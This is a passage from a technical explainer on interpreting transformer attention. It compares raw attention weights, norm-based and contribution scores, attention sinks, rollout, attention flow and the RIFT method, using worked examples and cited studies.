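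The choice of which English word to link to the German word affected the error rates more than the switch from weights to norms. The figures above use the English word the model has just read. Linking the German word instead to the English word the model was about to produce raised the best error rates to 47.7 percent for weights and 41.4 percent for norms. An accurate measure of a source's share can therefore still be misread as showing what the model uses that source for.

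### Adding the residual stream and normalisation

These scores cover only the attention output, which BERT adds to the residual stream before normalising the result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, showed that one can still write the outcome as a sum with separate terms for each source:

$$\tilde x_i = \sum_j g\Big(\sum_h a^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)\Big) + g(x_i) + \beta, \qquad g(u) = \frac{u - m(u)}{s} \odot \gamma$$

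Here $m(u)$ is the mean of the entries of $u$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the entries of the complete sum before normalisation. The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The decomposition is exact, but each source affects the other sources' terms through $s$.

With this sum one can ask how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions. If $m_i$ is the total of the terms from other positions and $p_i$ the total of the terms from position $i$ itself, the context-mixing ratio is

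$$r_i = \frac{\|m_i\|}{\|m_i\| + \|p_i\|}$$

The estimated share of an average vector in BERT-base that comes from other positions depends heavily on which parts of the layer one includes. It is 97.1 percent using raw attention weights alone and 85.2 percent after accounting for norms. Including the residual stream lowers it to 22.3 percent, and adding normalisation lowers it to 18.8 percent. Abnar and Zuidema's work on attention flow assumed that attention and the residual stream contribute equally, which would give 48.6 percent.

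The attention output is small for two reasons. In BERT-base, the value and output matrices shrink vectors on average, and heads put much of their weight on sources with short value vectors. This may explain why other researchers could remove the learned patterns of many heads, or make them uniform, with little loss in performance. A small share may still be important. At masked positions, where the model must fill in the word from context, the ratio rose to 19 to 30 percent in the middle and later layers, compared with 15 to 20 percent overall.

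Kobayashi and colleagues left out the feed-forward network. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) includes it by using Value Zeroing, which sets a source token's value vectors to zero and measures how much the layer's output changes at each position. This method covers the whole layer but no longer splits the output into a sum of contributions from each source.

### Correcting for direction

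A long vector can still add little to a result if others cancel it. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore measured how close each source's vector comes to the final sum. They call their method ALTI. Let $y_i$ be the output of the attention block, including the residual stream and normalisation, and let $T_i(x_j)$ be the part of it that comes from source $j$. Then

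$$d_{ij} = \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ik})}$$

The subscript 1 means that length is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Ferrando and colleagues chose this over the ordinary length because a few entries in these models are disproportionately large and would dominate the result if squared.

In the example, which leaves out the residual stream and normalisation, the output has length 0.66 by this measure. The three weighted vectors are 0.80, 0.34 and 0.46 away from it. The first is further from the output than a vector of zeros would be, so its score is set to 0. The other two score 0.32 and 0.20, so their shares are 0.62 and 0.38.

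Cunningham and Muça Cirone, in *Contribution Weights*, object that a distance cannot distinguish a source that reinforces the output from one that opposes it. In the example, ALTI indeed gives the opposing source the same share, zero, as it would give a source that added nothing. They instead project each source's vector onto the output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\; a_{ij} f(x_j)\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|o_i\|} \cdot \cos\big(o_i,\, f(x_j)\big)$$

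The three factors are the attention weight, the relative length of the projected value, and its alignment with the output. The scores sum to 1 and can be negative. To compare sources across heads, one uses the output of the whole attention layer as $o_i$. For the example, the formula gives:

| Source | Attention weight | Weighted vector | Norm score | ALTI share | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
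| 1 | 0.7 | (−0.14, 0) | 0.14 | 0 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.2 | (0.6, 0) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | (0, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

A contribution weight of 1.10 means that the second source alone would have moved the output 10 percent further in its final direction than it went, but the first source moved it in the opposite direction.

The table also shows that there is no single correct way to divide a vector into shares. ALTI gives the third source more than twice the share that the contribution weight does. If a later head reads only the second entry of the output, the third source supplied everything that head uses, and none of the scores shows this. The score Gema and colleagues used for retrieval heads avoids this problem by projecting onto the direction that favours a particular answer, which has to be chosen first.

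Contribution weights can also be hard to interpret when large vectors nearly cancel. The weighted vectors $(10, 0)$ and $(-9, 0)$ sum to an output of $(1, 0)$, so their contribution weights are 10 and −9. ALTI would set both scores to zero and could not normalize them into shares, although in a real model the position's own vector in the residual stream makes this unlikely.

Direction varies a great deal in practice. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone explained 45 percent of the variance in contribution weights for tokens after the first. Adding length raised this to 58 percent, while adding alignment instead raised it to 83 percent. Because a contribution weight is defined as the product of attention weight, length and alignment, these figures show only which factor's effect varies most, not that the score is right.

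### Removal tests

Researchers have again removed tokens to test whether the corrected scores identify the ones that matter. Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI's distance-based score with norms on three encoder models and four datasets, combining both scores across layers in the same way. They measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell when they removed the highest-ranked tokens and when they kept only those tokens. ALTI did better on both measures in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. On short film reviews, for example, removing BERT's top tokens lowered the probability by an average of 0.30 with ALTI's ranking and 0.13 with the norms' ranking. They used the ordinary length for both methods in this comparison, so the advantage comes from taking direction into account and not from ALTI's different measure of length.

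Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested four text-generating decoder models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B). They ranked tokens within each layer by their average score over all later positions, set the projected values of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They also tested two partial corrections between raw weights and contribution weights: weights times length, and that score divided by the length of the layer's output. Each correction improved the ranking, but dividing by the output's length added little, and alignment brought the largest gain.

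This is good evidence that raw weights are poor measures of a source's share, but weaker evidence for the exact form of contribution weights. The researchers ranked tokens by absolute value, so the tests do not show whether the sign is informative. They also did not compare against ALTI. When they ranked tokens across the whole model instead of within each layer, the advantage over the other scores narrowed. The removal method also favours scores that include the values, because zeroing a projected value that is already tiny can hardly change the sum.

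They also protected attention sinks from removal in the main tests, identifying them by a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the token that marks the beginning of a text. They did this because deleting sinks does disproportionate damage to a model, and they wanted to measure the influence of tokens with meaning. Sinks are the hardest case for the mixing reading because the model depends on them even though their share in the sum is small.

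### Why models have attention sinks

A sink usually forms on the first token, whatever that token means. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that give the first token an average weight above 0.8. These made up 46 percent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 percent in the 70-billion model and 78 percent in the 405-billion model. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token has unusually short keys as well as short values. It still gets the highest attention scores because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries of other tokens.

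On the no-op account, a sink with a value near zero gives a head that has nothing to add a harmless place for the weight that softmax makes it assign. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, express this as a gate. If the sink's value is approximately zero, the head's output is

$$o_i \approx (1 - a_{i,\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad \tilde a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{i,\text{sink}}}$$

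The weights $\tilde a_{ij}$ are those the other sources would have without the sink. A sink weight of 0.9 leaves their proportions unchanged but reduces their total effect to a tenth.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the beginning-of-text token, which has the shortest value vector, while the apostrophe has the longest. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that in tasks where a model should act only after a trigger, at least one layer of a softmax model must put nearly all its attention on the first token at some position without a trigger. With ReLU attention, which does not force the weights to sum to 1, no such sink is needed.

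Newer designs also support the no-op account. GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, so the weights on actual tokens can sum to less than 1. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by an explicit gate. Fu and colleagues report that neither model develops a sink on the first token, which is expected if a sink's function is to let a head do nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that the account's prediction of small values holds in BERT, vision transformers, LLaMA and OLMo, but that how training makes them small remains unclear.

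Barbero and colleagues add a reason why doing nothing is useful to the network as a whole. Each attention layer blends positions, and after many layers their vectors may become too similar to tell apart, which they call over-mixing. They measure mixing by how strongly a small change to token $i$ in the input affects the vector at position $j$ after $L$ layers, and derive the bound

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \;\le\; C^L \sum_{i \to k_1 \to \cdots \to j} \bar a^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

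The sum runs over all chains of positions that lead from $i$ to $j$, with one link per layer. Each $\bar a$ adds up the weights of all heads for a link, plus a term for the residual stream, and $C$ bounds how much any layer can amplify a change. Weight on the sink is not available for links between other positions, so sinks lower the bound. The derivation holds the attention patterns fixed.

In an experiment with Gemma 7B, the effect of changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further through the layers when the beginning-of-text token was left out. Among small models of about 120 million parameters, those trained on texts of only 128 tokens developed almost no attention sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed many.

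Removing the first token is an imprecise test of over-mixing, however, because it can also make the input unfamiliar to the model. Another of their models was trained with a fixed token at the start of every text, and removing that token raised its loss on new text from 2.69 to 7.56. That increase, and some of the spread in Gemma, may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from over-mixing. The results for text length are better evidence because each of those models ran under the conditions it was trained for. The over-mixing account is compatible with the no-op account, since the no-op account explains how a single head stays quiet and the over-mixing account explains why a deep network would benefit from having many quiet heads.

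Cunningham and Muça Cirone disagree with part of this picture. They argue that a sink actively suppresses other tokens instead of passively absorbing spare weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's projected values point slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' values agree with one another at about 0.2. Many tiny weights on tokens that share a direction could therefore add up to an unwanted push, and the sink would cancel it. They approximate the length of a head's output by

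$$\|o_i\|^2 \approx a^2\|f(x_1)\|^2 + 2a(1-a)\gamma + (1-a)^2\kappa^2$$

where $a$ is the weight on the sink, $\kappa$ is the typical length of the other tokens' combined value, and $\gamma$ is the inner product of that combined value with the sink's. Because $\gamma$ is negative, the output is shortest at a sink weight below 1.

The earlier example behaves the same way if we treat its first source as a sink and always split the remaining weight two to one between the other two sources. The output has a length of 0.50 when the sink's weight is 0.7. It shrinks to about 0.06 at a weight of 0.92, then grows to 0.20 at a weight of 1, where only the sink's own vector is left.

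The geometry is well supported, but its purpose is less certain. To show that the opposition matters, Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shortened the first token's values in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's predictions grew steadily worse. Shortening the values of a passive sink should not have this effect. But the intervention covered entire layers, including heads that do not use the first token as a sink and may need its content. Their averages also fit poorly with a purely suppressive role. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the first token received an average attention weight of 0.63 and an average contribution weight of 0.24. The contribution weight is much smaller, as the mixing reading predicts, but it is positive, so on balance the first token contributes in the same direction as the layer's output.

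### What "contributes little" means

Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to zero in Qwen3-8B, but only in the heads that use it as a sink, those that gave it an average weight above 0.75. The average score on nine benchmarks went from 70.36 to 70.38. When they did the same in all heads, the average fell to 64.10, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 75.42 to 50.27. They call the overall drop negligible, which is fair for the larger Qwen3-14B, where the average fell by one point, but not for Qwen3-8B. The first token's content therefore mattered in some of the heads that gave it less weight, but not in those that gave it the most.

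Setting a source's value to zero is different from removing the source. In the three-source example, setting the first value to zero but keeping its weight changes the output from $(0.46, 0.2)$ to $(0.6, 0.2)$. If the first source is removed instead, the softmax shares its weight between the other two, which now get 0.67 and 0.33, and the output becomes $(2, 0.67)$. The output's length increases from 0.50 to 2.11 because the first source, though it contributed little to the sum, had a weight that kept the other terms small.

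Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, tested this difference in vision transformers, which process image patches as tokens. When a sink's value was very short, setting it to zero barely changed the patches' final vectors. Stopping the head from attending to the sink or giving the sink an ordinary value was considerably more disruptive, as one would expect if the head was performing a no-op. In such a head, the large weight on the sink matters a great deal even though the head passes on almost none of the sink's content.

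That does not fully explain the damage in the language models. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed their tests to remove sinks, ranking by raw attention put the sinks at the top, and removing them made the models collapse immediately. Contribution weights ranked sinks lower, and the models declined more gradually. But Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, also got worse early on when they removed the *lowest*-ranked tokens, because most of the scores had placed some of its sinks there. All these removals set values to zero and left the weights in place, so they did not directly cause the softmax to shift the sink's weight to other tokens.

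Part of the damage probably comes from heads that do use the first token's content, as in the experiment by Fu and colleagues. Timing may also matter. Fu and colleagues changed the stored value only after the model had processed the prompt, while Cunningham and Muça Cirone changed values layer by layer as the model processed the text. Because the first token can attend only to itself, changing its value during processing also alters the vector at its own position, and the token may then stop working as a sink in later layers. Neither experiment tests this explanation.

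A low contribution score therefore means that little of a source's content entered the sum, given the weights the head had, but the model might still do worse without that source. Not all sinks have low scores. In the deeper layers of vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues also found sinks whose values have ordinary length and add nearly the same vector to every patch. Setting those values to zero changed the final vectors substantially. Replacing them with a sink's value from a different image changed the final vectors much less, which suggests that these sinks add mostly the same content for every image. Both kinds of sink appear as the same bright vertical stripe in a heatmap.

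## Following weights through many layers

A source's share in one layer's sum can be traced only to that layer's input. From the second layer on, the source vectors already contain content from other tokens, so a large share for one position may consist mostly of content it took from other positions. To read the weights as flow, one follows them back through all the layers to the input tokens. A token usually has an enormous number of routes to the answer, and the methods for scoring tokens differ mainly in how they combine those routes.

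### Weights as links in a network

Abnar and Zuidema build a network with one node for each position at each layer. Every node has links to the nodes it reads from in the layer below, and each link carries the attention weight averaged over the layer's heads. These links alone would leave out the residual stream, through which a position keeps what it already had. If $V_\ell$ holds the vectors entering layer $\ell$ and $A$ is the averaged attention pattern, they approximate the layer as

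$$V_{\ell+1} = V_\ell + A V_\ell = (I + A)\,V_\ell$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The rows of $I + A$ sum to 2, so halving them gives link weights that sum to 1 again: $R = 0.5A + 0.5I$.

Consider a model with two layers that reads three tokens and answers at the third position. In layer 1, position 2 gives position 1 a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, and position 3 gives the three positions 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In layer 2, position 3 gives them 0.2, 0.8 and practically 0. With the residual links included, the table for layer 1 and the answer position's row in layer 2 are

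$$R_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.1 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r_2 = (0.1,\; 0.4,\; 0.5)$$

A heatmap of layer 2 would show position 2 as the main source, but by that layer, 40 percent of the content at position 2 comes from token 1, if the approximation holds.

Rollout treats each weight as a proportion. To score a token, one multiplies the weights along every path from it to the answer and adds up the products. Token 1 has three paths. It can stay at position 1 in layer 1 and move to position 3 in layer 2 (1 × 0.1 = 0.10), go through position 2 (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), or move to position 3 at once and stay there (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). Its score is therefore 0.41, while tokens 2 and 3 score 0.29 and 0.30. Matrix multiplication does this for all tokens at once:

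$$P = R_L R_{L-1} \cdots R_1$$

The answer position's row of $P$ holds the scores, which sum to 1. The products resemble the weights of Elhage and colleagues' virtual attention heads, but rollout averages the patterns over heads and leaves out the matrices that act on the content.

Attention flow treats each weight as a capacity, like the width of a pipe. A token's score is the most that can flow from it to the answer without exceeding any link's capacity. The narrowest link limits each path, and paths that share a link must share its capacity. In the example, token 1 can send 0.1 through position 1, 0.4 through position 2 and 0.3 through position 3, for a total of 0.8. Tokens 2 and 3 can each send 0.5. These scores sum to more than 1 because each is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every link available. Flow is also much slower to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that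 its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout.

In the small verb-number model, the last layer's scores had rank correlations of 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow with the effects of replacing words. The first layer's raw weights reached 0.69, so tracing paths through all six layers gained little over using the first layer alone. In DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT trained here to classify sentiment, the correlations with input gradients were only 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for raw attention. Rollout's drop from 0.71 to 0.13 is partly due to comparing it with gradients instead of word replacement, since its correlation with gradients in the small model was 0.54.

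Results on images are also mixed. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) deleted image patches from the input of a small vision transformer in order of importance. The deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.22 for rollout's ranking and 0.48 for a random ranking. On MVTec, a set of photographs of industrial products, rollout did worse than RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image and measures the change in output.

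### Why path sums favour early tokens

One can also picture rollout as a random walk. A walker starts at the answer position in the top layer and, at each layer, steps to a position in the layer below with a probability equal to the link's weight. A token's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends at that token. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* that this chains together several Markov chains, which are processes where the next step depends only on the current position.

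They use the idea differently themselves, applying a single attention pattern over and over. If $v_n$ lists the chances of being at each position after $n$ steps, then

$$v_{n+1}^{T} = v_n^{T} A$$

The TokenRank score is the distribution on which the walk settles. It is modelled on PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by their links. A small chance of jumping to a random token guarantees that exactly one such distribution exists. In image models, patches of the same object tend to attend to one another, so a walk tends to stay within the object. Taking two steps instead of one helped separate objects from their background, with a mean average precision of 94.3, compared with 90.5 for the best earlier method.

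Erel and colleagues also masked patches in order of TokenRank and measured how much classification accuracy remained, with lower being better. For one family of image models, the result was 0.26, barely below the 0.27 they got when they ordered patches by the total attention each receives. For another family, DINOv2, TokenRank gave 0.64 and total attention gave 0.71. TokenRank therefore seems to be a useful summary of one attention pattern. It does not trace a flow, because a transformer applies each pattern only once and no later step of the computation corresponds to the walker's second step.

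In language models that generate text, such a walk can never leave the first position once it gets there, because that position can attend only to itself. A walk that repeats one attention pattern without the random jump would therefore always end on the first token. Rollout has the same problem, even though it uses a new pattern at each layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that if one combines attention patterns without residual links, the scores converge exponentially on the first token as depth increases, whatever the text is about.

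Even without a trap, deep rollout loses track of where the walk began. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, half the largest total difference between any two rows of a table:

$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}|$$

The coefficient is 0 when all rows are identical, and the coefficient of a product is never larger than the product of the coefficients. The table $R_1$ above has a coefficient of 0.7, so if each of 12 layers had that value, any two rows of the rollout could differ in at most 1.4 percent of their weight. Every position would then appear to draw on the same tokens in nearly the same proportions. Biccari and colleagues found that the rows did become more alike with depth in transformers that predict age from metabolic measurements. They use rollout to describe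 how attention spreads and state that it is not a causal explanation of the model.

The number of routes also favours early tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes the rule against reading later positions as a graph in which every position reads the first token, while only the last position reads the last one. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, count the routes from position $s$ to the answer position $t$ through $L$ layers:

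$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

In a model with 28 layers, the token just before the answer position has 28 routes to it, and a token 100 places back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$. If all links had equal weight, rollout from a token at position $s$ to the answer position $t$ would be proportional to the number of routes, and attention flow would be proportional to $t-s+1$.

Real attention weights are far from equal, but flow runs into a related problem. Since no position reads a later one, whatever token $s$ sends can reach the answer only from position $s$ or a later position. Its flow therefore cannot exceed

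$$\sum_{j=s}^{t} R_L(t,j)$$

the total weight of the answer position's top-layer links to those positions. This limit always falls as $s$ moves closer to the answer. In the three-token example it is 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and the actual flows of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 stay below it. In an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, Jin and colleagues found that the flow equalled the limit exactly, probably because the lower layers offer so many parallel routes that only the last links constrain it. Flow then has to rank tokens from earliest to latest, whatever they say. It did so in 383 of 384 test prompts across the Qwen3 models.

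Abnar and Zuidema had expected some of this. Their own model had no mask, and they advised correcting for the number of positions each node can read before applying either method to a model that generates text. Metzger, Siber and colleagues later rescaled attention flow in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) so that all tokens score the same when all capacities are equal. Jin and colleagues tested the uncorrected versions, so a corrected flow might still do better.

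### The best single route

Jin and colleagues avoid counting routes by scoring only the best one. They treat the network as an electrical circuit in which a link of weight $c$ has resistance $1/c$. Resistances along a route add up, and a token's score is the inverse of the lowest total:

$$\text{RIFT}(s) = \Big(\min_{\text{routes from } s}\; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{c_\ell}\Big)^{-1}$$

A weak link adds a lot to the total. For example, a link with a weight of 0.01 adds 100. Because every route uses one link per layer, a standard shortest-path algorithm can score all tokens in one pass from the top layer down, which takes a few milliseconds for short prompts.

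In the three-token example, the best route for token 1 goes through position 2 and has a resistance of 1/0.4 + 1/0.4 = 5. For token 2, staying at position 2 in layer 1 gives 1/0.6 + 1/0.4 ≈ 4.17. Token 3 never moves, and its resistance is 1/0.6 + 1/0.5 ≈ 3.67. The four ways of scoring the same weights disagree completely about token 1:

| Token | Raw weight in layer 2 | Rollout | Attention flow | RIFT |
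|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

Token 1 ranks first in rollout and flow because it has three moderately good routes. It ranks last in RIFT because each of the other two tokens has a route better than any of these.

Jin and colleagues tested which ranking is closer to the truth by replacing tokens and measuring the effect on the answer. Most prompts were artificial lookups, which contained a list of entries such as "river: M", filler text around the list, and a question about one entry. The rest were questions with one-word answers about Wikipedia paragraphs. In each prompt they chose 12 tokens, replaced each one twice, using a different random token of the same kind each time, and averaged the size of the two effects. They used three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with up to 4 billion parameters.

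Across nine sets of new prompts (576 prompts), RIFT's rank correlation with these effects ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. Rollout, flow and plain distance from the answer all stayed at or below 0.37 on every set. The effects are noisy, since those of two different replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT ranked the answer word first of the 12 in 115 of 128 prompts.

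They had originally expected a different score, effective resistance, to predict influence. This score lets current spread over all the routes at once, and in a first round of experiments it mostly tracked position. They then finalized the code, the comparisons and the criterion for success before testing RIFT on new prompts, which makes the result more credible.

Still, these tasks suit a method that looks for one strong route. In at least 94 percent of prompts in every set, the best route for the token that held the answer was a single jump. The token's content stayed at its own position for many layers, then moved straight to the answer position and stayed there, as one would expect from retrieval heads. A simpler score, the largest averaged weight that the answer position gives a token in any layer, did only 0.03 to 0.20 worse than RIFT. The results are therefore weaker evidence for tracing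 content through intermediate positions than they appear from the overall figures. Another single-route score, which considers only a route's weakest link, tied with RIFT on four of the nine sets.

Much of the correlation also comes from distinguishing relevant entries from filler. On the artificial prompts, a score that only marked the relevant entries would have had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70. Among the other tokens in those prompts, RIFT's correlation with the effects fell to between 0.19 and 0.33, although those effects were small and hard to measure reliably. No prompt was longer than 307 tokens, every answer was a single token, and the Wikipedia test used only questions the model had answered correctly. Jin and colleagues hypothesize that RIFT succeeds because content travels along a few strong routes.

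### How much comes through the residual stream

RIFT and standard rollout both assume that the residual stream supplies half of each layer's output. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements in BERT suggest that this is far too little, and Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, show how much the choice matters. They replace the fixed half with a share $\lambda_\ell$ measured in each layer:

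$$R_\ell = (1-\lambda_\ell)\,I + \lambda_\ell A_\ell, \qquad \lambda_\ell = \frac{\|X_\ell\| + \|\text{Attn}_\ell\| - \|X_{\ell-1}\|}{2\,\|X_\ell\|}$$

Here $X_{\ell-1}$ and $X_\ell$ are the residual streams before and after attention, and $\text{Attn}_\ell$ is what attention adds. The formula divides the length of $X_\ell$ between $X_{\ell-1}$ and $\text{Attn}_\ell$, accounting for whether they reinforce or cancel each other.

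If attention's share in the three-token example were 0.2 instead of 0.5, rollout would give tokens 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0.16, 0.17 and 0.67. Token 1 would drop from first place to last, as it did with RIFT, even though rollout still adds up every path.

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how sensitive the predicted token's probability was to each input position, then averaged the results over many texts (1,000 in the main test) to get a profile of influence by position. They then calculated how far the influence in a rollout profile would have to shift, as a fraction of the text's length, to match the measured profile. The average over 30 combinations of model and dataset was 0.62 for rollout without residual links, 0.60 when residual links were given the usual share of one half, and 0.09 when their measured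 shares were used.

The measured profiles were often U-shaped, with more influence at the beginning and end of a text than in the middle. According to Herasimchyk and colleagues, the mask shifts influence toward early tokens, while the residual stream and the encoding of word order shift it toward recent ones. Their analysis implies that a fixed residual share only delays the collapse onto the first token. In their model of an infinitely deep network, rollout avoids the collapse only if attention's share shrinks quickly enough across layers for the sum of the shares to stay finite.

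This success is compatible with Jin and colleagues' finding that rollout predicts influence badly, because the two studies tested different things. Averaging over many texts removes almost everything that depends on particular words. For the models with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, Herasimchyk and colleagues even removed the content from the attention scores and used only the mask and the distance penalty. A rollout built this way gives the same scores for every text of the same length, so it can describe a position's typical influence but cannot identify the important word in a given prompt. Jin and colleagues tested whether rollout could identify important words, using tokens whose effects were almost unrelated to their position.

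Neither study tried a rollout with measured residual shares on individual prompts. It would probably favour early tokens less than standard rollout does, but we don't know whether it would also find the right words. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) objects that methods like rollout reveal only internal routing, not a token's influence on the prediction.

### When rollout would be exact

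Rollout would give the correct shares in a very simple model with no feed-forward layers and no normalisation. Suppose each of the model's $H$ heads copied its source vectors and divided them by $H$, so that $f^h(x) = x/H$. The heads' outputs would then add up to the averaged pattern $A$ times the input $V$, and each layer would compute exactly $(I + A)V$. Real models differ from this in several ways that affect the scores.

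Rollout treats all processing of content as copying. It gives a sink with a projected value near zero as much credit as a word with the same weight and a large value. Feed-forward layers can also change a vector so thoroughly that the proportions of its former content no longer mean much. Surprisingly, when Jin and colleagues corrected RIFT's weights for the lengths of the value vectors, RIFT did about equally well on the artificial prompts and slightly worse on the Wikipedia questions. The raw weights appear to be good enough for finding one strong retrieval route.

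Averaging the heads creates paths along which no content moves. In the earlier induction-head example, rollout multiplies the previous-token head's weight on the first "cat" by the induction head's weight on "sat", and so attributes part of the answer's content to "cat". The prediction does depend on the first "cat", but the trace of "cat" was used only to match the query and was not copied into the answer.

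In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give one of the few explicit defences of averaging across heads. In small transformers that classify the nodes of a graph, they found that different heads' attention patterns were never negatively correlated, and concluded that the heads complement one another. However, those models had at most two layers and two heads, and heads with similar patterns can carry opposite content, as the name mover and copy suppression heads do in GPT-2 small. Erel and colleagues suspect that plain averaging dilutes the useful heads, so they weight each head by how long a random walk stays in clusters of its attention pattern.

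Attention weights are never negative, so a path can only add to an input token's score. But contributions to a prediction often oppose each other. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, split the score of the predicted token into contributions from individual feed-forward units and attention channels in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net result, which would mean about eight units in favour and seven against for every unit of net support. These figures are for parts of the model, not input tokens, so they do not measure how often two tokens cancel. But they make it risky to assume that every route from a token helps the answer.

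### Routes built from contributions

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) keeps the network but drops most of these simplifications. It includes separate links for each attention head, as well as links for the residual stream and the feed-forward layers. It scores each link by using ALTI's measure of closeness to compare the vector the link adds with the sum it contributes to. It therefore measures the residual stream's share instead of assuming a fixed value. Vectors that oppose the sum score zero, which at least prevents them from counting as support.

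They also compare each link's score with a threshold, such as 0.04, instead of multiplying scores along paths. Starting from the final vector at the answer position, they keep every link above the threshold, then repeat the step from each node those links lead to. This produces a small part of the network, called the routes, instead of a score for each token.

On the indirect object sentences, the routes in GPT-2 small contained most of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching, and several others that were active in almost every sentence. Ferrando and Voita compared these sentences with versions containing three different names, which removed the extra heads because they were equally active in both. Some of these heads attend to the previous token and seem useful for almost any text. Processing 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching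 method.

A second task shows why Ferrando and Voita consider patching fragile. The model is given a sentence saying that something lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. Earlier researchers had compared such sentences with ones in which the first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found the same heads at work in both, which makes sense because a number after 01 must also be larger. The heads that compare numbers became less important only when they changed the ending to 00. Their own method needs no comparison sentence, although the choice of threshold also affects its result.

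The method still takes the attention weights as given, so its routes do not explain why a head attended where it did. A link's score measures how much the link contributes to the next vector, but much of that vector may have no bearing on the answer. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used the method alongside path patching to study multilingual models, reports that the method tends to find larger circuits with more general-purpose parts.

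### The Shapley result for attention flow

The main theoretical argument for attention flow comes from game theory. Suppose several players earn a payoff together, and $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ would earn on its own. A player's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the $n$ players could join:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i})\big]$$

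where $S_{\pi,i}$ is the group of players who join before $i$ in the order $\pi$. No other division of the payoff meets a standard set of fairness conditions, one of which is that a player who never adds anything gets nothing. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that attention flows are Shapley values if the players are tokens in the same layer. They also argue that raw attention weights, rollout and leave-one-out scores cannot be, apart from degenerate cases.

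The payoff in this game is the total flow through the network when only the tokens in $S$ may send anything. The calculation uses the attention weights from a single run, without removing tokens from the text or looking at the model's output, so the fairness conditions hold for the flow network, not for the model. An attention sink can have a large flow even if its projected value is zero and its content therefore adds nothing to any later vector. Because softmax weights are never exactly zero, every token that the answer position can reach counts as a contributing player, even if removing it from the text would leave the output unchanged.

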